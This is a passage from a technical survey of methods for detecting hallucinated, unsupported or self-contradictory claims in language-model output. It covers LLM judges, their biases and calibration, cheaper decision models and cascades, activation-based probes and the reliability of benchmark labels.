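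In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026) audited 790 explanations of why a website recommended a hotel or a brand of coffee. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the explanations, and GPT-5.2 judged whether the product's verified attributes supported each environmental claim. GPT-5.2 accepted 99.2% of the explanations. One of the six it rejected had turned "recyclable packaging" into packaging that will be recycled. The standard must still have been fairly loose, because GPT-5.2 accepted nearly all of a group of explanations that had to present an attribute's benefits, for example that a hotel with an environmental certificate is "helping preserve the planet for generations to come".

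Without a definition, the judge must supply its own, and two judges may then disagree about a detail like "twelve regions". *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that judges' scores correlated less with human scores when the prompt lacked the evaluation criteria, and that leaving out a reference answer lowered the correlation less. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three models marked essays from the Thai bar exam. Agreement between them fell from 0.77 (1 is perfect agreement) to 0.57 without the grading rules and to 0.47 without the model answer. The two papers differ on which omission matters more, but the first measured agreement with people and the second measured agreement among models.

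Published evaluations often lack careful definitions of what the judge is rating. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, compared three papers that had judges rate the fluency of summaries from the same benchmark. One used the benchmark's definition of fluency with a confusing addition, one used its own definition, and one gave none.

A clear definition helps only if the judge follows it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 medical conversations by keeping the chatbot's reply fixed and reversing the meaning of the criterion. Every verdict should have flipped, but only 16.8% did in the pairs with Gemma and 32.2% in those with LLaMA. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty because a small model wrote them, though the researchers looked them over by hand. A user can run a similar test by asking the judge once whether an explanation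 contains a contradiction and once whether it is free of contradictions.

The source material a judge receives also matters. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied what judges received on seven benchmarks and found that this made more difference than the choice among three judges whose prices differed at least tenfold. When a system revised its answers using feedback from a judge that lacked the relevant material, the answers were worse than before revision. About a tenth of the source provided almost all of the benefit.

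### Several questions in one call

A single call can ask for several judgments, such as whether the explanation contradicts itself, whether the source supports it and how convincing it is. This risks a halo effect, in which a good impression on one dimension raises the scores on the others. The survey explanation reads smoothly and reaches the right verdict, which might make a judge more lenient about its contradiction. Chehbouni and colleagues cite research in which judges confused fluency with relevance and relied on their own reading of criteria that the prompt had defined. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists a related bias, overlooking faulty reasoning steps when the final answer is correct.

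Human raters also show a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares 12 language-model judges with human raters on two sets of school essays. When the models and humans used the same scoring scheme, no model showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two human raters.

The usual remedy is to judge each criterion in a separate call. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this on 5,003 verdicts with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each model judged the criteria for a text in separate calls, and later judged them all in one joint call. Between 12% and 24% of the verdicts changed, depending on the model. Some of this was noise, because repeating a joint call changed 7% to 14% of the verdicts in a smaller sample. Accuracy hardly changed. Of 27 comparisons, four showed a clear difference, and two of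 those favoured the joint call.

Separate calls required nearly five times as many requests but cost only about 1.8 times as much with Luna and Gemini, because most of the expense was for the text the models generated for each verdict. Separate calls are therefore an affordable precaution, but they don't reliably improve accuracy. A separate call still seems sensible for a yes/no question about self-contradiction, because a convincingness score doesn't help answer it.

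### Results on five kinds of error

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, by Haozheng Liu, Zhaoqian Xue and colleagues, compares recent judges in detail. The researchers assembled 9,852 test items from six public datasets, covering five kinds of error. Each item has a yes/no question about one kind of error, and some texts appear twice because they are used for two kinds.

One judge was gpt-6-sol, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI. The other five were Jev from TypeSafe, d1 from Liquid AI, Clef from Cloudflare, Decider from Perplexity and gpt-6-luna from OpenAI. These five are decision models, which return only a label and a probability for each permitted label. All six judges received the same definitions, which also listed what did not count. For example, a factual mistake was not by itself a self-contradiction. The table shows balanced accuracy.

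| Kind of error | Items with the error | gpt-6-sol | Best decision model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts established facts | 344 of 1,621 | 81.6% | 78.9% (Decider) |
| Invents or overstates facts | 339 of 1,616 | 82.0% | 82.7% (gpt-6-luna) |
| Conflicts with the source or lacks its support | 943 of 2,675 | 82.7% | 82.7% (Decider) |
| Contradicts itself | 538 of 1,646 | 77.1% | 73.3% (Decider) |
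| Breaks an instruction | 1,600 of 2,294 | 78.9% | 71.1% (Decider) |

On these figures, gpt-6-sol was 5.6 points better at finding content that the source contradicts or doesn't support than at finding self-contradictions. Haozheng Liu and colleagues caution that the kind of error is confounded with the dataset, so the gap doesn't establish that self-contradictions are harder to find. All the items on source errors come from RAGTruth, a collection of answers, summaries and descriptions that models wrote from supplied material, while the self-contradictions come from the ContraDoc documents and the ROSCOE reasoning chains.

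Scores within the self-contradiction items differ by much more than 5.6 points. gpt-6-sol scored 77.7% on ContraDoc and 65.2% on ROSCOE. Within ROSCOE, it scored 84% on school mathematics but only 48%, no better than guessing, on reasoning about whether one sentence entails another. The ROSCOE labels may partly explain the low scores, because the question used to collect them also mentions incoherent reasoning.

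On ContraDoc, gpt-6-sol caught 69% of the contradictory documents and flagged 13% of the clean ones. GPT-4o, an older model, did about as well after reviewing its own answer. gpt-6-sol found 93% of the contradictions that the dataset's creators made by inserting a sentence, but 53% of those they made by replacing one. It also did far better on negations and numbers (90%) than on conflicting emotions or perspectives (40%), much as GPT-4 did. These results are not the limit of what current judges can do, since gpt-6-sol was not OpenAI's strongest model and the prompt asked it for a verdict without an explanation.

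Although gpt-6-sol and Decider tied on source errors, Decider missed more errors and gpt-6-sol raised more false alarms. Decider may also do worse on explanations by current models than the table suggests. On texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, its balanced accuracy was 54%, against 80% for gpt-6-sol. It did much better on texts by Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which were weaker writers. Decider also found 96% of the faulty texts with three or more marked errors but only 57% of those with one, and an explanation by a current model is more likely to contain one error than several.

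Decider's advantages are cost and speed. Judging all 9,852 items cost about $0.21 with Decider and $30.80 with gpt-6-sol. Decider answered in 0.3 seconds on average, compared with 2.1 seconds for gpt-6-sol.

### Whether a judge's confidence means anything

If a judge gives a 20% probability that an explanation contains an error, its verdict is "no error" and its confidence in that verdict is 80%. A judge is well calibrated if about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. To measure this, one sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence and computes the expected calibration error:

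ECE = Σ (n(m) / n) × |acc(m) − conf(m)|, summed over all bins

Here *n* is the number of verdicts, *n(m)* is the number in bin *m*, *acc(m)* is the share of verdicts in that bin that are right, and *conf(m)* is the bin's average confidence. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts with confidence 0.95, 80 of them right, and another 100 with confidence 0.65, 60 of them right. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.10. A perfectly calibrated judge would score 0.

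With ten bins, gpt-6-sol had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.157 and gpt-6-luna had 0.187. The other four decision models scored between 0.083 and 0.136. All six models were overconfident on average. gpt-6-sol reported a confidence of at least 0.9 for 88% of its verdicts, and these included 69% of its mistakes. The comparison is not quite fair, because gpt-6-sol had to write down its own confidence estimate, while the decision models return probabilities by design.

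Good calibration alone doesn't make confidence useful. A judge that was right 80% of the time and always reported a confidence of 0.8 would have an ECE of 0, but a reviewer couldn't tell which verdicts to recheck. Haozheng Liu and colleagues therefore also used AUROC to measure how well confidence separated correct verdicts from mistaken ones. The decision models' average AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.73. Confidence was less informative for self-contradictions than for source errors.

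Calibration also varied more between datasets than between models. The dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in the decision models' overconfidence, and the choice of model for 15%. Anyone relying on a judge's probabilities would need to check them on explanations like the ones it will judge.

### Passing doubtful cases to another judge

Even a moderately informative confidence score can save money. In a confidence cascade, one judge, usually a cheap model, evaluates every item and passes the ones with the lowest confidence scores to a second judge, usually an expensive model.

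Haozheng Liu and colleagues built cascades from decision models alone, with the most accurate model first. For source errors, Decider judged every item, and Jev made the final decision on the 20% where Decider was least confident. This cascade's balanced accuracy was 84.6%, about two points above gpt-6-sol's. It cost about 5 cents per thousand items, or 1.25% of gpt-6-sol's $4.10.

The researchers chose those settings as the best of 36 combinations, using the same items on which they reported the result. Some combination will do unusually well on any set of items by luck, so the highest score overstates how well the cascade would do on new ones. To estimate by how much, they chose the settings on four fifths of the items, tested them on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every fifth had served as the test. Balanced accuracy fell to 84.2%. The lead over gpt-6-sol shrank from 1.95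 to 1.59 points, and its 95% confidence interval now included zero. These estimates are still slightly too high, because the researchers had picked the models and their order using all the items.

For self-contradictions, every cascade setting that passed any items to a second judge did worse than Decider alone, which was already about four points behind gpt-6-sol. A second judge can only correct mistakes it doesn't share with the first, and the judges' mistakes overlapped most on self-contradictions. For every pairing of Decider with another decision model, both models were wrong on more than half of the self-contradiction items that at least one of them got wrong.

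Rao and Callison-Burch found the same obstacle in other tasks. They built cascades that passed doubtful verdicts from Jev or Decider to one of three language models, Luna, Gemini or DeepSeek. Even with thresholds chosen on the test items, the cascades beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points. But on most of the nine test sets, a cascade matched the best of the three language models for less than half its cost.

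### Explanations that win the judge over

A plausible explanation can lead a judge to accept a wrong answer. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges that take both images and text. Each judge received a picture, a question about it and a proposed answer, and had to decide whether the answer was right. The researchers varied only the explanation that came with the answer.

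| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Ordinary justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The judges became more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong, but their ability to tell the two apart did not clearly change. Their overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Deliberate persuasion did not increase acceptance more than a plain justification did. Generic text with no reasons specific to the answer slightly increased rejections instead.

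The effect was smaller on easy questions, which the judges could answer correctly themselves 93% of the time. On these questions, the judges rejected 77% of wrong answers when given persuasive arguments, down from 84%. On the main questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna instead rejected more wrong answers when an explanation came with them.

Cai and colleagues tried several changes to the prompt. The two that worked best were instructing the judge to decide conservatively and asking it to answer the question itself before judging. On average, both made the judge reject more wrong answers, but the benefit depended on the model. The conservative instruction raised the rejection rate by 22.7 points for Gemma 3 12B and lowered it by one point for InternVL3.5 8B.

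The judges in this experiment assessed an answer, not the explanation that accompanied it. It is still unknown whether plausible wording sways a judge as much when it compares each claim in an explanation with an article. The result applies most directly to prompts that ask whether a verdict is right. For those prompts, the judge could first reach its own verdict from the source, in a separate call that leaves out the explanation.

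### Judges that favour related models

Judges also tend to favour text from their own model family. This is hard to measure, since a Qwen judge may prefer Qwen's responses because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing how judges from four families judged the same responses. No judge rated its own output. Each family's responses still got more support from that family's judge than from the other three, with gaps ranging from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Familiarity may be part of the reason, since the judges could predict text from their own family more easily.

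These judges chose the better of two responses, which is partly a matter of taste. Favouritism also occurs when the criterion is objective. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can verify, such as whether code passes a test. When code had failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to judge wrongly that it had passed if GPT-5 had written the code as it was if an unrelated model had. Such mistakes were rare, as GPT-5 was right on 97% of its verdicts overall. Part of the gap arose because GPT-5's own failures were harder to spot, but among outputs of similar difficulty the ratio was still between 7 and 15, except in the easiest group, where it made no such mistakes on its own code. On simple writing instructions, such as avoiding commas, 11 of 12 judges favoured their own text, though the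 effect was statistically clear for only two.

The obvious way to reduce this bias is to use a judge from a different developer, which is why Halimeh and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check text by Claude. Another is to take a majority vote among several judges. In the test on writing instructions, a committee of five judges from different families was less biased than its members and at least as accurate, though some bias remained. Separate calls do not help, since Pombal and colleagues found slightly more favouritism when judges received one criterion at a time.

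A judge from another developer may still make the same mistakes for other reasons. Rao and Callison-Burch examined 84 of Jev's most confident verdicts that disagreed with the human label. Luna, Gemini and DeepSeek, from three other developers, gave the same answer as Jev 96% of the time, whereas independent mistakes would have matched about half the time. Human raters had disagreed with one another on most of these items, so some labels may be doubtful. Even so, agreement between judges from different developers is weaker evidence that a verdict is right than it appears.

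## Reading the model's internal activations

Some detectors use the intermediate results that a language model computes as it processes text. The model has a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called activations or a hidden state, which the next layer takes as input. LLaMA 2 7B has 32 layers, each producing 4,096 numbers per token. A single number is rarely easy to interpret, but together the numbers may indicate that a statement is false or that the model has stopped using the source.

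### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, built a probe called SAPLMA in four steps:

1. They collected 6,084 short statements with true or false labels, on six topics such as cities, animals and chemical elements. Most false statements took a value from the wrong row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34".
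2. They ran each statement through a language model and recorded one layer's activations at the last token.
3. They trained a small neural network on the activations from five topics to estimate the probability that a statement was true.
4. They tested it on the sixth topic, then repeated the process with each topic left out in turn.

To check a new statement, researchers run it through the same model and give the probe the activations from the same layer. Testing the probe on a topic that wasn't in its training data matters because it could otherwise score well by learning which cities are in which countries.

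Using activations from the best of five layers, SAPLMA was right 71% of the time with OPT-6.7B and 83% with LLaMA 2 7B, where guessing gives 50%. When OPT-6.7B was prompted for a verdict with a few examples, it was right 54% of the time. Its activations therefore contained information that its answers did not reveal.

SAPLMA did worse on 245 sentences written by OPT-6.7B. Its accuracy was at most 64%, or 71% after the researchers used some of these sentences to choose a better threshold. GPT-4 got 84% by answering whether each sentence was true. SAPLMA was also sensitive to wording, giving "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" a probability of 0.99 but 0.05 when the rare word "basketeer" replaced "basketball player". *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), which retested SAPLMA on altered statements, argues that models' representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance.

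Applying such a probe to an explanation raises two further problems. Azaria and Mitchell processed each sentence separately, but in an explanation, the activations at the end of the third sentence also reflect the first two. They suggest subtracting the activations recorded at the end of the previous statement, but did not test this. More importantly, SAPLMA estimates whether a statement is true, regardless of any source. If the pollsters really did work in twelve regions, a perfect version of SAPLMA would rate that claim as true even though it does not appear in the article.

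### Measuring how much the model uses the source

Other detectors check for signs that a model is making too little use of its source. They rely on attention, the mechanism by which a model combines information from earlier tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head assigns the available tokens weights that add up to 1.

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, compare the average weight on the input, *A(input)*, with the average weight on the text the model has already written, *A(new)*:

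Lookback ratio = A(input) / [A(input) + A(new)]

If a head gives 0.002 of its attention to each of 300 input tokens and 0.008 to each of 50 new ones, the input gets 60% of the attention in total, but the ratio is only 0.2 because it compares averages per token. LLaMA 2 7B has 1,024 heads, so each new token yields 1,024 ratios. Lookback Lens averages each head's ratios over a passage and passes the averages to a logistic regression, a simple classifier that learns a weight for each head.

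The researchers trained the detector on LLaMA 2 7B's summaries and answers, with GPT-4o marking the unsupported passages. On passages whose boundaries GPT-4o had already marked, the AUROC was 0.91 for answers and 0.89 for summaries. It fell to between 0.82 and 0.85 when they trained on one task and tested on the other. In practice, a detector has to find the boundaries itself, and with fixed windows of eight tokens, the AUROC on a new task was only 0.66. A probe on hidden states scored about 0.58 in the same test.

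Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, separate the use of the source from the use of knowledge the model acquired in training. Their method computes two scores for each new token:

- **External context score:** For each attention head, take the 10% of source tokens with the highest weights, average their final-layer activations, and measure how similar the result is to the new token's activations.
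- **Parametric knowledge score:** Convert the activations before and after a feed-forward layer, a part of the model that stores much of its learned knowledge, into probabilities for the next word. The score is the difference between the two sets of probabilities (their Jensen–Shannon divergence).

A low context score and a high learned-knowledge score suggest unsupported content. In LLaMA 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had a higher average context score on supported responses than on unsupported ones. Feed-forward layers near the end of the model also added more learned knowledge to the unsupported responses. Disturbing the heads and layers most closely linked to these errors worsened the model's predictions of supported text more than disturbing others did, which is some evidence of a causal link.

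They also found that the model attended to the relevant information and then lost it more often than it ignored the information altogether. This is a problem for Lookback Lens, which uses only attention weights, because those weights can look normal even when the model later loses the information.

### When the prompt contains the answer

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) argues that flawed tests explain much of the reported progress in this field. It compares 22 methods, including probes, SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy (which measures how much repeated answers vary in meaning), on six datasets. In four of the datasets, the prompt contained both a correct answer and a wrong one, so a detector could succeed by recognising differences in wording, without any sign of the model's uncertainty.

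To measure this, they added a baseline that uses no activations. It scores the word overlap between the wrong answer and the reference answer, giving rare words more weight. The table shows AUROC for this baseline and two probes on Llama 3.3 70B. DRIFT, the researchers' own probe, uses the changes in activations between four of the upper layers.

| Dataset | Answers in the prompt | Word overlap | SAPLMA | DRIFT |
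|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general questions) | Yes | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| MedHallu (medicine) | Yes | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Yes | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Legal cases | Yes | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| HaluBench (questions from several fields) | No | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth (support from a source) | No | Not applicable | 0.46 | 0.47 |

On HaluEval, DRIFT did no better than counting shared words. When the model wrote its own answers to the HaluEval questions, DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. A high score on HaluEval is therefore weak evidence that a method can detect errors in ordinary use.

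The probes looked better on HaluBench, where SAPLMA and DRIFT both averaged 0.88 across 12 models, while SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.56. But HaluBench may also contain wording cues. *PARALLAX* describes word overlap as no better than chance on freely generated text, yet its results table gives word overlap a score of 0.77 on HaluBench. A version of DRIFT trained on HaluEval also scored 0.73 on HaluBench and 0.51 on RAGTruth, as one would expect if HaluEval and HaluBench shared such cues.

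RAGTruth is the most relevant dataset for studying unsupported content, because its human labels record whether a response agrees with the supplied material. According to the paper's introduction and conclusion, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but in the results table a probe that measures how activations vary over ten samples scored 0.78, and a method called PRISM scored 0.39. All the RAGTruth results come from Llama 3.3 70B, since the other 11 models were tested only on TruthfulQA and HaluBench.

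### Conflicting results on RAGTruth

Several other papers report much higher scores on RAGTruth. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests SAPLMA on four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives results for ReDeEP. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) describes probes on models that read a response instead of writing it. *SIRIN* (2026) tests probes separately on each of RAGTruth's three tasks.

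| Detector | AUROC on RAGTruth | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | Hussain and Kantarcioglu |
| SAPLMA, four smaller models | 0.70 to 0.78 | Li, Fang and colleagues |
| ReDeEP, LLaMA 2 7B | 0.75 | *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* |
| ReDeEP, LLaMA 2 13B | 0.82 | *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* |
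| Probes on a separate reader model | Up to 0.83 | *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* |
| Best probe on each task | 0.83 to 0.88 | *SIRIN* |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between AUROCs of 0.46 and 0.75. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained on 400 responses and tested on 100, and with that test size the margin of error on an AUROC near 0.5 is roughly 0.12 either way. The small training set may matter more. The same number of examples was enough on HaluBench, but whether a source supports a response may be harder to learn than whatever separates the answers there.

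Detectors with the same name also differ between papers. In *PARALLAX*, SAPLMA is a logistic regression on the last token's activations, whereas *OpenHalDet* uses a neural network. MIND scored 0.51 in *PARALLAX* and up to 0.84 in *OpenHalDet*, but the *PARALLAX* version learned from automatic guesses about which responses were wrong, while the *OpenHalDet* version learned from actual labels.

Another difference is who wrote and labelled the responses. In *OpenHalDet*, each model wrote its own, and GPT-4o-mini labelled them by comparing them with reference answers. RAGTruth's human labels are for responses written by six older models, so a probe on Llama 3.3 70B that uses those labels examines the activations of a model reading the response rather than the one that wrote it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the separate reader models in the table did well.

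Some of the higher scores may largely reflect differences in error rates between tasks. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) lists how often each model's RAGTruth responses contain an error. For LLaMA 2 13B, the rate is 95% for descriptions written from structured data, 40% for answers and 31% for summaries. If the three tasks were equally common, a detector could reach an AUROC of about 0.79, close to ReDeEP's 0.82, by ranking every description as most suspect, then every answer, then every summary, without checking any claims. For LLaMA 2 7B, the same ranking would give 0.69, compared with ReDeEP's 0.75. *PARALLAX* lists its RAGTruth sample as news and question answering, so the sample may have contained few descriptions, which would make this shortcut less effective.

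Testing each task separately, as *SIRIN* does, removes that shortcut. But if a test pools responses from several models, a detector can still benefit from recognising which model wrote each response. On question answering, 52% of LLaMA 2 7B's responses contain an error, compared with 4% of GPT-4's. A detector that ranked answers only by which model wrote them would get an AUROC of about 0.76 on five of the six models.

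Activations probably contain some information about whether a claim is supported, since several research groups found it with different methods. It is unclear how much they contain, and the result in *PARALLAX* is too narrow to establish an upper limit. A more convincing test would compare responses by one model on one task, with enough labelled examples to train the probe properly.

### Access to weights and labels

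Running these detectors requires a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of their leading models. One can instead run the finished explanation through an open model and probe that model's activations, as *Grounding Probes* (2026) also proposes. The probe is then a kind of trained judge of the text, since it no longer shows what happened inside the model that wrote it, and its accuracy has to be compared with that of other judges. On RAGTruth, a small language model trained on the same task reached an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94, and *SIRIN*'s best probes scored 5.5 to 9 points lower.

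Probes also need labelled examples, though SAPLMA and DRIFT came close to their best results on TruthfulQA with only 250. But Lookback Lens dropped to 0.66 on a new task, which suggests that users would need to label some explanations of the kind they want to check.

The main advantage is speed. Once the activations are available, SAPLMA takes about 0.1 seconds per item on Llama 3.3 70B, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that SelfCheckGPT takes about ten minutes because it has to generate ten more responses. ReDeEP is less practical for long sources because it stores the full table of attention weights, as *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) points out. A text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as much memory for those weights.

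### Why uncertainty may not track support

Many of these methods look for signs of uncertainty in the model, but uncertainty can be low even for a claim that the source never mentions. If the model learned about the twelve regions in training, it may write that claim with no sign of uncertainty, and the detector would miss it. The detector would also wrongly flag a surprising figure that the model copied correctly from the article if the model's uncertainty about it was high.

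On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the probe that measures variation in activations scored an AUROC of 0.27, far worse than guessing, because the model's activations varied less when it repeated a popular myth. Reversing the score would give 0.73, but a user would need to know in advance that the model was confident in its errors.

Uncertainty still helps somewhat in detecting details that a model makes up because it has nothing better to write. In *OpenHalDet*, a simple score based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words reached an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.74 on RAGTruth. *PARALLAX* reports an AUROC of only 0.52 for a similar score.

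Measuring how much a model uses the source is closer to what a fact-checker needs, but a model can use the source and still misrepresent it. It could attend closely to the sentence about 52% support yet write that most respondents opposed the plan, and ReDeEP might miss the error. It could also rely on learned knowledge to calculate correctly that a tenth took neither side, and ReDeEP might then flag a supported claim.

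## Where the reference labels come from and how they go wrong

A detector's score depends on the reference labels as well as on the detector. If an annotator overlooks "across twelve regions" in the survey explanation, a detector's correct flag on that phrase counts as a false positive.

### Who or what assigns the labels

Crowd workers can label thousands of items cheaply, but checking a text against a long source is slow, and a hurried worker may rely on an overall impression instead. Labels made this way presumably favour detectors that also respond to how plausible a text seems.

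Training reduces annotators' mistakes but doesn't eliminate them. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* introduces Trivia+, a benchmark of answers based on long passages. After two rounds of training, its 18 annotators were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two of them agreed. If their mistakes had been independent, two who agreed would have been right at least 92% of the time, so the annotators probably shared some mistakes. The researchers therefore collected up to six labels per sentence.

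Experts know the definitions better, but they are expensive and usually label only a few hundred items. The experts are often the researchers themselves, so their labels may favour detectors that apply the rules the way the researchers do.

Planting errors, as in the ContraDoc documents, avoids most of this work. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) gives the usual reasons: natural errors are infrequent, unpredictable and costly to annotate. But a model told to plant an error may fail, and the supposedly clean text may contain a natural error. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) lists planted errors among the causes of wrong labels, along with mistakes that a benchmark inherits from an older dataset.

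Planted errors may also be easier to detect than natural ones. Trivia+ compares detectors on HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers, and on two sets of natural errors. The balanced accuracies below are calculated from the precision, recall and accuracy it reports.

| Detector | HaluEval (planted) | RAGTruth answers (natural) | Trivia+ (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 83% | 77% |
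| Mistral 7B, trained on each dataset | 99.6% | 81% | 74% |

The prompted judge did about as well on planted errors as on RAGTruth, while the trained detector was nearly perfect on HaluEval and much worse elsewhere. This suggests that planted errors mainly raise the scores of detectors that can learn patterns in the output of the model that planted them, such as the wording cues that *PARALLAX* found in HaluEval.

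Detectors trained on planted errors can still catch real ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained a detector on errors that a model had planted in peer reviews of scientific papers, then tested it on 1,161 real reviews. The detector caught all 20 errors that annotators had found, but its false-positive rate was 22.1%. If that rate applies to whole reviews, it also raised about 250 false alarms.

Belikova and Rykov call benchmarks semi-natural when their errors fall between natural and planted. They give the example of PsiloQA, whose builders had a model answer questions without the passage it needed. The model made its own mistakes, but more often than in normal use.

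Labels from another model are the cheapest, and their errors tend to be false alarms. In *LEMON* (2026), Qwen2.5-32B labelled new responses for RAGTruth, and its main error was flagging sound text. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for VERISCORE, which checks claims against search results. Where human annotators reached a consensus, they confirmed 97% of its "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones.

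Model-made labels also favour detectors that resemble the labelling model. On Trivia+, a model's labels were right 74.9% of the time. A judge model prompted with a few examples was 73.8% accurate against human labels and 93.0% accurate against the first model's labels. The higher figure measures agreement between the two models, including on their mistakes.

### Measuring agreement between annotators

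The usual check on human labels is to have several people label the same items. Raw agreement can be misleading when errors are rare. Suppose that two annotators, A and B, look for self-contradictions in 100 explanations:

| | B flags | B passes |
|---|---|---|
| A flags | 4 | 4 |
| A passes | 4 | 88 |

They agree on 92 explanations, but mostly because both pass nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

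κ = (p(o) − p(e)) / (1 − p(e))

Here *p(o)* is the observed agreement and *p(e)* the agreement expected by chance. Each annotator flags 8% of the explanations, so *p(e)* = 0.08² + 0.92² = 0.853, and κ = (0.92 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853) = 0.46. If each had flagged half of the explanations and they had still agreed on 92, κ would be 0.84.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − D(o)/D(e), where *D(o)* is the observed disagreement and *D(e)* is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of annotators, missing labels and ordered categories. In this example it is also 0.46. Fleiss's kappa also measures agreement among more than two annotators. For all three measures, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

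Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, compared groups of annotators on whether short texts were consistent with their sources:

| Annotators | Raw agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Three crowd workers per text | 60.5% | 0.07 |
| Two experts, before discussion | 75.7% | 0.49 |
| Two experts, after discussion | 93.2% | 0.85 |
| GPT-4 with four different prompts | 85.3% | 0.71 |
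| Four different models | 77.5% | 0.52 |

The crowd workers' 60.5% was barely above the roughly 57% expected by chance. These workers had little screening and no special training, so better-prepared workers might do better. The experts had a harder task than the other groups because they judged only texts where the models' labels differed from the original. On such texts, GPT-4's kappa fell to 0.57 and the crowd workers' to zero.

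High agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels. GPT-4's score of 0.71 measures its agreement with itself, so a mistake it makes with every prompt counts as perfect agreement. Discussion between annotators can correct an oversight, but it may also let the more persuasive annotator prevail. A benchmark should therefore report agreement both before and after discussion.

### When one bad sentence does not fail the text

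Most summarization benchmarks define a summary as faithful only if the source supports every sentence. But many collect just one label per summary, so annotators have to apply that rule themselves. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested whether they do.

Five open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters judged every sentence of the summaries in four benchmarks. Each judge's sentence verdicts were combined into a summary score in two ways, by taking the minimum, which is the strict rule, and by taking the mean. Each score was then correlated with the human label for the whole summary. On HaluEval, for example, the largest judge's mean score had a correlation of 0.47 with the human label, and its minimum score had 0.39.

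They also looked for summaries labeled "faithful" even though all five judges had flagged the same sentence. An annotator reviewed the flagged sentences in up to 25 of these summaries per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Judges for which the mean fitted better | Share of "faithful" summaries with a sentence flagged by all five | Flagged sentences confirmed as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
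| AggreFact-Other | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The other six flagged sentences from AggreFact-Other were unclear, and the annotator judged none of them faithful.

A noisy judge could also make the mean fit better, because one false alarm is enough to change the minimum. To address this, Zhang and colleagues prove that the minimum must correlate better if human labels follow the strict rule and the judge's error rate per sentence is low enough. They labelled 492 sentences by hand to estimate the judges' error rates and concluded that every judge was accurate enough.

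This is weakest for AggreFact-Other, which includes answers and isolated claims as well as summaries. Of the 61 labelled sentences, 54% were fragments or unclear, which left 28. One judge had an error rate of 0.286 against a limit of 0.322. The paper reports a confidence interval entirely below the limit, but the usual margin of error for 28 sentences is about 0.17 either way.

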